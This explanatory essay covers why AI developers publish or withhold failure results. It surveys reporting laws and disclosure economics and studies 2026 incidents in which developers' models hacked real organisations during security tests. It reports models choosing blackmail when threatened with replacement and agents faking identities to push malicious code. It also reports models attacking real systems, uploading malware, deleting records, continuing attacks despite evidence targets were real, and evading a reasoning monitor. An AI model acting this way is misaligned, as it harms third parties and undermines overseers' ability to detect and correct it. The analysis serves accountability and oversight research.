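# Why institutions publish or hide AI failures, and how to weigh their reports

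## What counts as an AI failure result and who decides whether it is published

When an AI system misbehaves or breaks down, the organisation that built, tested or used it is usually the first to know. This may be a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, an arms manufacturer, an armed force, or a government laboratory such as the UK AI Security Institute. Unless somebody got hurt or an outsider noticed, the organisation generally decides whether the public hears about the failure. Some failures appear within weeks in a long technical report, others emerge in court years later, and presumably some never become public. Readers of the published accounts therefore have to judge both whether each account is right and what kinds of failure are missing.

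A failure result is evidence, from a test or ordinary use, that an AI or automated system behaved unsafely or did not work. An incident report is an account of one failure, given to the public, a regulator or an affected party. A single failure may lead to several conflicting incident reports, or to none. An interested source is a person or institution that stands to gain or lose depending on what others believe about the failure it reports. The developer is nearly always an interested source, but so are its competitors, a victim with a claim for damages, and a charity that raises money by warning about the danger.

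*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused harm and "near misses", which could have caused harm but did not. It excludes "issues", which are flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. "Failure result" is a broader term because it also includes flaws that researchers find in a laboratory, where nobody could be hurt.

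### Designed tests, test accidents and harm in use

In a designed test, researchers create conditions meant to bring out bad behaviour. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, cites an experiment that put 16 models in simulated companies and threatened them with replacement. The models sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information. Such a result shows that a model can act this way under pressure the researchers chose, but gives little idea of how often it would do so elsewhere. Because the test leaves no real victim and often has no outside witness, whoever holds the result has almost complete discretion over whether to publish it.

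A test accident is a failure that the testers did not intend and whose effects escape the test. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe security exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had been told they had no internet access. The models did have access, and they reached real systems. In one case a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Outsiders may notice such an accident, but they may see only an intrusion and not know that an AI test caused it.

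Harm in real use happens after people have started to rely on a system. One of Wei and Heim's examples is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The injured party usually knows at once, and insurers, police or courts may get involved, which makes it much harder for the developer to hide the failure.

The line between a test result and a real incident is not always clear. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These included inventing false identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

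The figure of 10 in 122 at least has a denominator, which a single incident report lacks. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and describe the record as "selected by disclosure", so they do not estimate how often such incidents happen.

### From the engineer to the public

Organisations handle failure results differently, but some stages are common. An engineer or tester notices something odd in logs or a transcript and decides whether it is a failure, a bug in the test or unimportant. Managers judge how serious it is and whether to assign staff to investigate. Lawyers check whether a statute requires the organisation to report it, what its contracts forbid, and how a plaintiff could use a written account. Press staff work on the timing and wording. An executive then decides whether to publish the result in a blog post, in a system card (the document in which an AI company describes a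 model's tests, risks and safeguards at release), or not at all. If an outside evaluator (an organisation other than the developer) ran the test, its agreement with the developer may determine which of them can publish.

A failure result can go unpublished without anyone choosing to hide it, because at any stage an engineer may file it as a bug or nobody may be assigned to investigate it. Suppression is a decision to withhold, delay or narrow a failure result that the holder could have released. Outsiders can't tell this apart from neglect.

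Whoever publishes a failure also decides how to word it. Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. They treat Anthropic's labels "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as names for patterns of behaviour, not traits of the model. They also object to the developer's use of "misalignment", because it keeps attention on what happens inside the company and away from the platforms and victims involved in the same event. An accurate account of what happened can come with a debatable account of the cause, and the developer often holds the transcripts a critic would need to challenge it.

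Outsiders learn of a failure result by one of six routes:

- The holder publishes it. This is voluntary disclosure if no law, court or press inquiry forced it.
- The holder confirms it after a journalist asks. The journalist then has some say over the timing and the questions.
- The victim speaks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, wrote on July 16, 2026 about an automated attack on its systems, and KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that OpenAI's disclosure of its own models' part came days later.
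- Someone inside leaks it, usually in part, and the leaker may be an interested source as well.
- A court or regulator extracts it. The documents are hard to disown, but they cover only what somebody thought to demand.
- A government declassifies it, that is, lifts a legal restriction that it had imposed on national security grounds.

### Why a holder publishes or withholds

The motives that recur in arguments about disclosure are these:

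- Funding and sales. A failure can frighten off customers, investors or a defence ministry, while a dramatic account of one can advertise how capable the product is.
- Reputation. An admission may embarrass the organisation or earn it a name for candour.
- Legal liability. A written account may become evidence in a lawsuit, though silence carries its own liability where the law demands a report.
- Competition. Details may show rivals how a company works, and a finding about a whole class of systems may hurt rivals more than the publisher.
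- Policy advocacy. A holder that wants a law passed, weakened or stopped has more use for some failures than for others.
- Threat inflation. Some holders benefit from presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports.
- Security. Publication may teach attackers how to repeat the failure.
- The wish to warn others. Other developers may have the same fault, and users may need to protect themselves.

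*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers several of these considerations for models that companies use in-house. It lists the exposure of proprietary methods, help to attackers, damage to reputation and attention from regulators as reasons against disclosure. The reasons it gives in favour are trust and a developer's desire to look better than its competitors. The paper discusses incentives in general and does not establish which of them decided any particular case.

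One act can serve several motives. A company that publishes how its model found a serious software flaw warns the people who run the software, shows customers what the model can do, and gives its lobbyists an example. The staff involved may not agree on which of these was the main purpose, and an institution probably doesn't have a single "real" motive for an outsider to uncover.

An institution's motive affects how likely it would have been to publish the same claim if it were untrue, or to keep quiet if the truth were worse. Economists have a formal theory of this choice. But a motive does not show that a report is false. A locksmith who warns about a weak lock hopes to sell a better one, and the warning may still be true.

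### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. As signed, it applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones with annual revenues above $500 million. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

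Most of the law's reach depends on how it defines a critical safety incident. Any one of four things qualifies:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as the result;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

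"Catastrophic" means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or escape from human control.

The evaluation exclusion applies only to the deception clause. It lets a developer provoke deceit in a test without having to report it to the state. Most test accidents don't have to be reported because nobody died and the damage stayed below a billion dollars. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10, 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. *California’s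 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the veto a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since asked the state to toughen it.

By the time they release a new frontier model, SB 53 requires large developers to have published summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. As worded, the ban covers exaggeration as well as understatement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than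 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in that class.

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, but only one operates in practice so far. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026.

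The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for that duty. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle and has no billion-dollar threshold, so a break-in by a model under test could well qualify in Europe, though it did not in California.

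Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on hiring or credit. It was due to start in August 2026. An amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) has since postponed the rules that classify such systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment does not name Article 73 when it moves those dates, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, treats the reporting duty as starting on the same dates.

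New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Wei and Heim list China and South Korea as having rules too. Automated cars have separate crash-reporting rules.

### What remains the developer's choice

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to tell the public about a particular incident; the reports go to officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the news outlet CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators' copies may have gaps where a company has claimed trade secrets. California's Office of Emergency Services will issue an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027.

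In California the developer also decides whether to disclose near misses, and intrusions into other people's systems that injure no one and cost less than a billion dollars. A company does not have to publish results from models it never releases; a large developer need only send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a company should make public about such models. The developer is also the first to decide whether an event meets a legal definition.

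Employees who disagree with that decision have limited legal protection. SB 53's whistleblower section protects staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, not to a newspaper. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The Act largely does not cover government use, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Secrecy law may instead determine what the public learns about failures there.

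There is a serious argument for confidentiality. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that the same system can rarely be used both to learn from incidents and to punish them, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the voluntary reporting system and guarantee anonymity. But confidential reporting leaves the public less informed. When a California developer has announced no incident, the public cannot tell whether it had none, had one below the reporting threshold, or filed a report that the state may not release on request.

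## What economic theory says about silence and voluntary disclosure

Suppose companies could not lie, but no law forced them to disclose anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that companies would still reveal everything they knew, including bad news. Both used nearly the same argument, which economists call unraveling. The result rarely holds fully in practice, and most later research has been about why.

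### How silence unravels

Suppose five AI developers have models that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, with 5 the safest. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know only the range, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer.

1. If nobody publishes, customers treat every model as average, a 3. The developer with the 5 can do better than that, so it publishes.
2. The silent models now average 2.5, so the developer with the 4 publishes.
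3. The silent models average 2, so the developer with the 3 publishes.
4. The silent models average 1.5, so the developer with the 2 publishes.
5. Only the 1 remains, and customers who hear nothing know the score.

These steps can happen all at once. Customers who can follow the reasoning assume from the start that a silent developer scored 1, so every developer with a better score publishes immediately.

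Grossman showed that this reasoning holds without competition, even for a monopolist that customers have never dealt with and will never meet again. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller who labels a box "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label is presumably empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality that the statement allows, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

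Milgrom gives a short proof. Any seller can report the exact truth about his product, so the report he chooses must earn him at least as much as the truth would. Rational buyers' estimates must be right on average across all products, so if buyers overrated some products, they would underrate others. But a seller whose product they underrated would have told the truth instead. Buyers' estimates are therefore correct for every product. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude that produces this result "extreme skepticism".

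He also considers a buyer who has time for only some of a seller's results. The seller then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The same rule would suit a reader of a system card that gives twenty reassuring test results out of an unknown number.

### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling depends on four conditions, and AI developers meet none of them fully.

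- **Outsiders can check the claims.** Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that its model is safe resembles the doctor's claim. Even a precise test score is hard to check without the model and the transcripts.
- **Disclosure is free.** In practice it can hand evidence to a plaintiff or a method to an attacker.
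- **Outsiders know that the firm has the evidence.** Milgrom admits that his buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- **Outsiders are sceptical of silence.** They have to ask why a company said nothing, and to draw the harshest conclusion.

Grossman argued that when nobody can check a seller's claims, the seller can offer a warranty against a breakdown that everyone would notice. Buyers will then suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly agree in advance to pay for harm done by its model. The promise would cover only as much as the developer could pay, which matters if the harm could run to billions of dollars.

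### When the firm may have nothing to report

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the condition that outsiders know the firm has evidence. Some firms in his model have none and cannot prove it, so a firm with bad news can pass for one of them. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds the same obstacle in a family of later models. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that shows investors only the latest part of its trading record. The investors don't know when trading began, so they can't tell how many poor weeks the manager has cut. Readers of AI test results are in a similar position when a developer does not say how many runs it made.

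A simple version of Dye's model shows how much silence should worry an outsider. Let x be the safety of an AI model, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, the developer has evidence that reveals x exactly. The developer wants outsiders to believe x is as high as possible. Let t be the safety outsiders expect when they hear nothing. A developer with evidence publishes it if x is above t and keeps quiet if x is below t, so t is also the developer's threshold for publishing.

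A silent developer is in one of two situations:

- It has no evidence. This has probability 1 − p, and the expected safety is 1/2.
- It has evidence that x is below t. This has probability p·t, and the expected safety is t/2.

The belief t has to be the average of these two expectations, weighted by their probabilities:

t = [(1 − p)·(1/2) + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

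t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a general equation for Dye's model that yields the same threshold when x is uniform. In the model, the share of silent developers that are hiding something is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the developer has evidence (p) | Threshold, and belief after silence (t) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
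|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When p is 0.5, silence is weak evidence because it lowers outsiders' estimate only from 0.50 to 0.41. A developer can safely hide any result in the worst 41% of the range. When p is 0.99, the developer hides only the worst 9%, but outsiders who hear nothing should be nearly certain that the developer is hiding something. Full unraveling returns only as p approaches 1, and the approach is slow. Outsiders would have to be about 99.99% sure that the developer had evidence before the threshold fell to 0.01.

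Outsiders can therefore infer more from silence when they know that the firm has looked for problems. A rule that made developers list the tests they had run, even without the results, would put pressure on them to publish the results. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers work a little like this, because outsiders have reason to be suspicious if they notice that a summary omits an obvious test. They can infer much less from silence about a near miss during an internal exercise, because they do not know that the exercise took place.

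Dye's model leaves it to chance whether a firm has evidence, but a developer decides how hard to look for it. Jin and colleagues, in a review of earlier theory, mention that sellers may choose not to test a product so that nobody can later demand the results. A developer that expects people to read its silence harshly is tempted to do the same, so pressure to publish could in principle lead to less testing. Dye's model also treats evidence as a single number whose meaning everyone accepts, but people can disagree about what an odd entry in a test log means.

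### How sceptical people are in practice

Outsiders in Dye's model still reason perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether real people do. In the experiment, disclosure was free, lying was impossible, and everybody knew that the informed player had the information. Any failure of unraveling would therefore have to come from how people reasoned about silence.

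In the main sessions, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds at a Harvard Business School laboratory, in new anonymous pairs each round. A computer picked a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the true number was. In theory, a sender should report every number from 2 up, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

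Senders usually reported the good numbers. In the 2018 revision of Jin and colleagues' working paper, they reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, and 3s more than 80% of the time. But they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time, and 1s only 11% of the time.

This was a sensible response to how receivers guessed. Among players who got no feedback between rounds, the numbers that senders withheld averaged about 1.8, while receivers guessed about 2.3. A sender with a 2 therefore did slightly better by withholding it. Senders seemed to know this, since their estimates of the average guess were close to correct. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. They thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the real figure was about 42%, so they guessed too high when senders stayed silent.

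The mistake was hard to correct. Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when the stakes were ten times higher. They still guessed too high in sessions where they had also played as senders. Showing players how often everyone had reported each number made no significant difference either. Telling receivers the true number after every round did work. In the last 15 rounds of those sessions, they guessed 1.50 on average, against a true average of 1.46.

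People who follow AI companies rarely get feedback of that kind. They may learn what a silence covered only years later, or never. In the simple model above, outsiders who drew no conclusion from silence would still expect a safety of 0.5, and the developer could hide the worse half of its results even with p at 0.99. Professional investors and regulators may be more alert than students playing for an average of $26.60. But Jin and colleagues also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory: film studios keep their weaker films from critics until release, and audiences apparently do not fully allow for it.

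### Why firms sometimes publish bad news

In Dye's model a firm never publishes a result below its threshold, but real companies publish bad news regularly. Bertomeu and colleagues explain this by giving each firm a private cost of disclosure, c, which outsiders cannot see. If P is the value that investors put on a silent firm, a firm worth x publishes when

x − c ≥ P

Investors set P at the average value of the firms that stay silent. Dye's model is the special case in which c is infinite for a firm with no evidence and zero for every other firm.

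The cost c can also be negative, when the firm benefits from publishing or suffers from silence. If P is 0.4, a firm worth x = 0.2 hides its news when c is zero. If silence would expose it to a lawsuit and c is −0.3, then x − c is 0.5, which is above P, so it publishes. An AI developer might have a negative cost when a victim is about to speak or it expects a leak.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could choose to forecast earnings. Forecasts ranged widely on both sides of what analysts expected. Good news made a forecast slightly more likely. The fitted equation implies a 38% chance of a forecast when earnings were one standard deviation above expectations, and about 30% when they were one below. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of 4.0. If costs follow the bell curve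 the model assumes, about a third were negative. These estimates are inferred from which companies chose to publish, since the costs weren't observed directly.

Bad news from a company is therefore not necessarily a sign of unusual honesty. The company may have had a private reason to publish that year and none the year before. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if terrible outcomes are common enough, investors can mark down silent firms so heavily that disclosure is worth a moderate cost. That may be relevant to AI, where the worst outcomes are very bad.

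The model suits earnings forecasts better than it would suit AI. A company reports its actual earnings within about a year, which shows whether its forecast was accurate, while a claim about an AI system's safety may never be tested this way. The estimates also assume that the cost of publishing doesn't depend on how bad the news is. At an AI company, a worse failure probably brings greater liability, so the cost would rise with the severity of the news. When Bertomeu and colleagues allow for such a link, their data no longer determine a single set of estimates.

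### Why old bad news comes out late

A developer decides both whether and when to publish. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a firm whose condition switches at random between good and bad. At an unpredictable date, the firm privately receives one piece of hard evidence about its condition on that day. It can release the evidence immediately, later or never, and it wants outsiders to think well of its current condition as much of the time as possible.

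If outsiders can verify the date of the evidence, the firm releases good news immediately, since waiting cannot make old evidence look fresh. It holds bad news back for a while. As the bad news ages, it does less damage, because the firm's condition may have improved since. Meanwhile, outsiders grow more doubtful of a firm that still hasn't shown them anything good. The firm publishes the bad news when outsiders would think equally well of it whether it published or stayed silent.

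Suppose that a developer is equally likely to start in good or bad condition, that each condition lasts six months on average, and that evidence takes twelve months on average to arrive. Kolb and Zhou's equations then give a delay of about seven months. At that point, outsiders put the chance that the developer is in good condition at 45%, whether it publishes or not. The developer still gains from publishing, because outsiders know that evidence arrives only once and so won't hold its later silence against it.

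Without a verifiable date, a firm cannot prove that its bad news is old, and an impatient firm may then withhold it for a very long time. Kolb and Zhou construct one outcome in which such firms release bad news only in bursts at set intervals, so that outsiders cannot tell old news from recent news, and another in which they never release it, because outsiders would assume that any bad news was recent. A firm with a high reputation may also withhold a good result for a time and then present it as new.

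If the bad condition never ends, the prediction changes again, and the firm never publishes its bad evidence, dated or not. This suggests that a developer will more readily admit a fault in a model it has since replaced than a fault that every model of the same design still has. Outsiders can also use the dates in an incident report. A long gap between discovery and publication is consistent with strategic delay, but also with a slow investigation or the time needed to repair the fault.

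In Kolb and Zhou's model, the firm receives only one piece of evidence and cannot improve its own condition, whereas AI developers run tests continually and fix some of the problems they find. The model also omits victims, leakers and reporting deadlines, any of which could force a developer to publish earlier than it would like. A date helps outsiders only if they can verify it, which is difficult when the developer keeps the logs.

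### When an alarming result also sells the product

All these models assume that a sender wants outsiders to believe that its product or condition is good, and that everyone agrees on what good means. This may be the least realistic assumption for AI developers. A result showing that an AI model can break into computer networks is a reason for a regulator to worry and for some customers to buy.

A small change to the five developers' story shows how much depends on this. Measure safety from 0 to 1 again, and suppose for simplicity that a model's capability is exactly 1 − x, so that the most dangerous model is also the most capable. Let the developer's reward be the outsiders' estimate of its safety plus k times their estimate of its capability:

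x + k(1 − x) = k + (1 − k)·x

If k is below 1, the developer still wants to look safe, and unraveling proceeds as Grossman described. If k is above 1, the order reverses: the developer with the most alarming result publishes first, the next most alarming follows, and the developers that stay silent are those whose models are safe and unremarkable. If k is exactly 1, the developer has nothing to gain from either reassuring or alarming news.

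Outsiders seldom know k, and it surely varies with the audience and the kind of failure. A developer might gain from showing that its model can find flaws in software, but hardly from reporting that its chatbot gave a child dangerous advice. Where k is high, a developer is also tempted to exaggerate, and the unraveling models are of little help there because they rule out false statements. They are more useful for failures that make no developer look good, such as a car that does not detect a pedestrian or an interceptor missile that misses. If outsiders know that a company has tested for such a failure but published nothing, they have good reason to think the results were poor.

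## One faulty test setup at Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026

By July 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests with fictional targets. All four companies had used test environments from the same outside firm, Irregular, and a fault in the setup had left those environments connected to the internet. The models mostly used basic hacking techniques. Some, but not all, of them stopped once they recognised that a target was real.

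Companies rarely get the same bad news at the same time, so outsiders can rarely compare how they handle it. In this case, all three companies learned in late July that their models had done something embarrassing and possibly unlawful. Neither California's AI law nor the EU's required them to tell the public. Anthropic published within a week, Meta confirmed its case after a press report in early August, and Google said nothing until mid-September. This comes close to a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control change one factor while most others stay the same. The comparison is imperfect because the break-ins did unequal damage, and because Anthropic found its own cases while Irregular told the other companies about theirs.

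### Who knew, and when

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. It began on July 23 and halted its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. The search covered 141,006 test runs, and by July 24 Anthropic had identified three incidents. On July 27, it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

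Irregular seems to have checked its work for other clients next. OpenAI (2026) wrote on August 4 that Irregular had told it about an incident on July 29. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before Anthropic's search. If so, the other three companies probably learned of their cases only because Anthropic had looked for its own.

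| Company | How and when it learned | When the public learned | Approximate gap | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 23–24 | July 30 | 1 week | OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure |
| OpenAI | Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | 1 week | Anthropic's report |
| Meta | Irregular, late July | August 5 or 6 | 1 week | A press report |
| Google | Irregular, late July | September 18 | 7 weeks | A press report |

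Some press accounts get this sequence partly wrong. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) says Irregular informed all four developers and dates all the incidents to May. Google's incidents did happen in May, but Anthropic's go back to January, and Anthropic informed Irregular of them.

Both companies have confirmed that Irregular was involved in an OpenAI incident. That incident was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In Irregular's test, the internet connection was open, and a model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this in a post that also covered two unsanctioned actions by one of its models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The institute published its own account of those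 tests the same day, so OpenAI could not have kept those two actions secret.

### The reasons the companies gave

Anthropic only briefly explained why it published. In July it commended OpenAI for reporting the Hugging Face break-in and urged other developers to search their own records, and in September it mentioned a "desire to disclose incidents quickly". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to name the companies that the models had hacked. Anthropic also withheld most of the transcripts to protect those companies, but as promised, it later released one from a run in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public code repository.

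Meta said far less. The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then told Fortune that a model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). NPR's reporter called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" and said the company would not give more details of what its model had done (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

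The two reporters' dates for Meta differ by a day. Osmonbekov dates the press report to Thursday, August 6, a day after Meta unveiled a coding tool called Muse Code. Huo says Meta's statement came out the same day Meta announced Muse Code, which would be August 5.

The only reason Meta gave for saying so little was that it was still investigating. It promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". It is unclear whether Meta has published one. Sabin's article on the Google case, about six weeks later, mentions Meta's breach but no retrospective.

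Google confirmed its three break-ins on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. It had judged that the incidents "did not require public disclosure", in the words of The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures.

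Google's reason probably describes AI law correctly. But the same laws applied to Anthropic, which published anyway, so they cannot explain why the two companies acted differently.

Google may also have meant that the incidents were minor, and some reporting supports that. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information from the systems it entered, and Sabin writes that it stopped once it identified the companies as real. But a minor incident is also easier to admit. In early August, Google could have described its case as less serious than Anthropic's and shared the criticism with three competitors. Because it waited, its case drew separate news coverage.

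Irregular helped keep Google's case hidden. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had asked the firm whether the same fault had affected any other clients. A spokesperson replied that an investigation was under way and that the firm could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had notified every relevant developer in late July, so it must already have known about Google. Its contract with Google may have barred it from saying so.

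Irregular's answer left outsiders unable to tell whether a silent firm had anything to hide, as in Dye's model. They could learn almost nothing from Google's silence in August, because they had no particular reason to think Google had used the faulty environment. If Irregular had publicly named the affected clients, even without details, each would have had to explain itself.

### How Anthropic's account changed

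On July 30, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it believed they had therefore concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It conceded that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone to lengths that were less than ideal.

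In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic now described both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

On September 9, Anthropic went further in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It judged the models' behaviour misaligned and called the two problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In July it had inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning, and it now said that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis.

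The new judgement rested partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. This counts against the July explanation, since a model that attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated should have attacked less often as the evidence that they were real grew stronger.

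In July, Anthropic had listed among its grounds for "cautious optimism" that its most recent model, an internal research system, stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. In a second experiment, researchers reran that episode, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thought the original result might have been "a lucky outcome".

The September report also added a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's first search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its August 31 post still listed three incidents. Anthropic may have held the fourth back for a few days, or it may not have finished checking.

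After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe ones. Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct has an obvious weakness. Anthropic reports that a separate monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The wider search did find that incident again.

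Even the description of the damage changed. In July, Anthropic said that the most serious case involved stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to a diagram in the September report, the model in that case downloaded user data in bulk and "deleted records". The July report mentions no deletion.

Anthropic attributes the shortcomings of its first analysis to its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible because it published a week after it began searching. But all of these revisions made the company look worse than it had in July. The missed incident is little evidence of bias, because an incomplete search can only undercount. The changed interpretation is better evidence, because a hasty analyst could as easily have been too harsh on the models as too lenient. Still, one event is not enough to tell whether the July interpretation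 reflected a company's natural preference for the kinder explanation or was just the obvious first guess about models that kept writing that they were in a simulation.

The September judgement is largely a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms its maker's interests and so is less likely to be made if it is false. Anthropic gave up a flattering comparison with OpenAI that it had made six weeks earlier. It also applied the word "recklessness", which has a legal meaning, to software that had broken into other people's computers. When The Record asked whether the affected organisations were considering legal action, neither Irregular nor any of the three developers then known to be involved answered.

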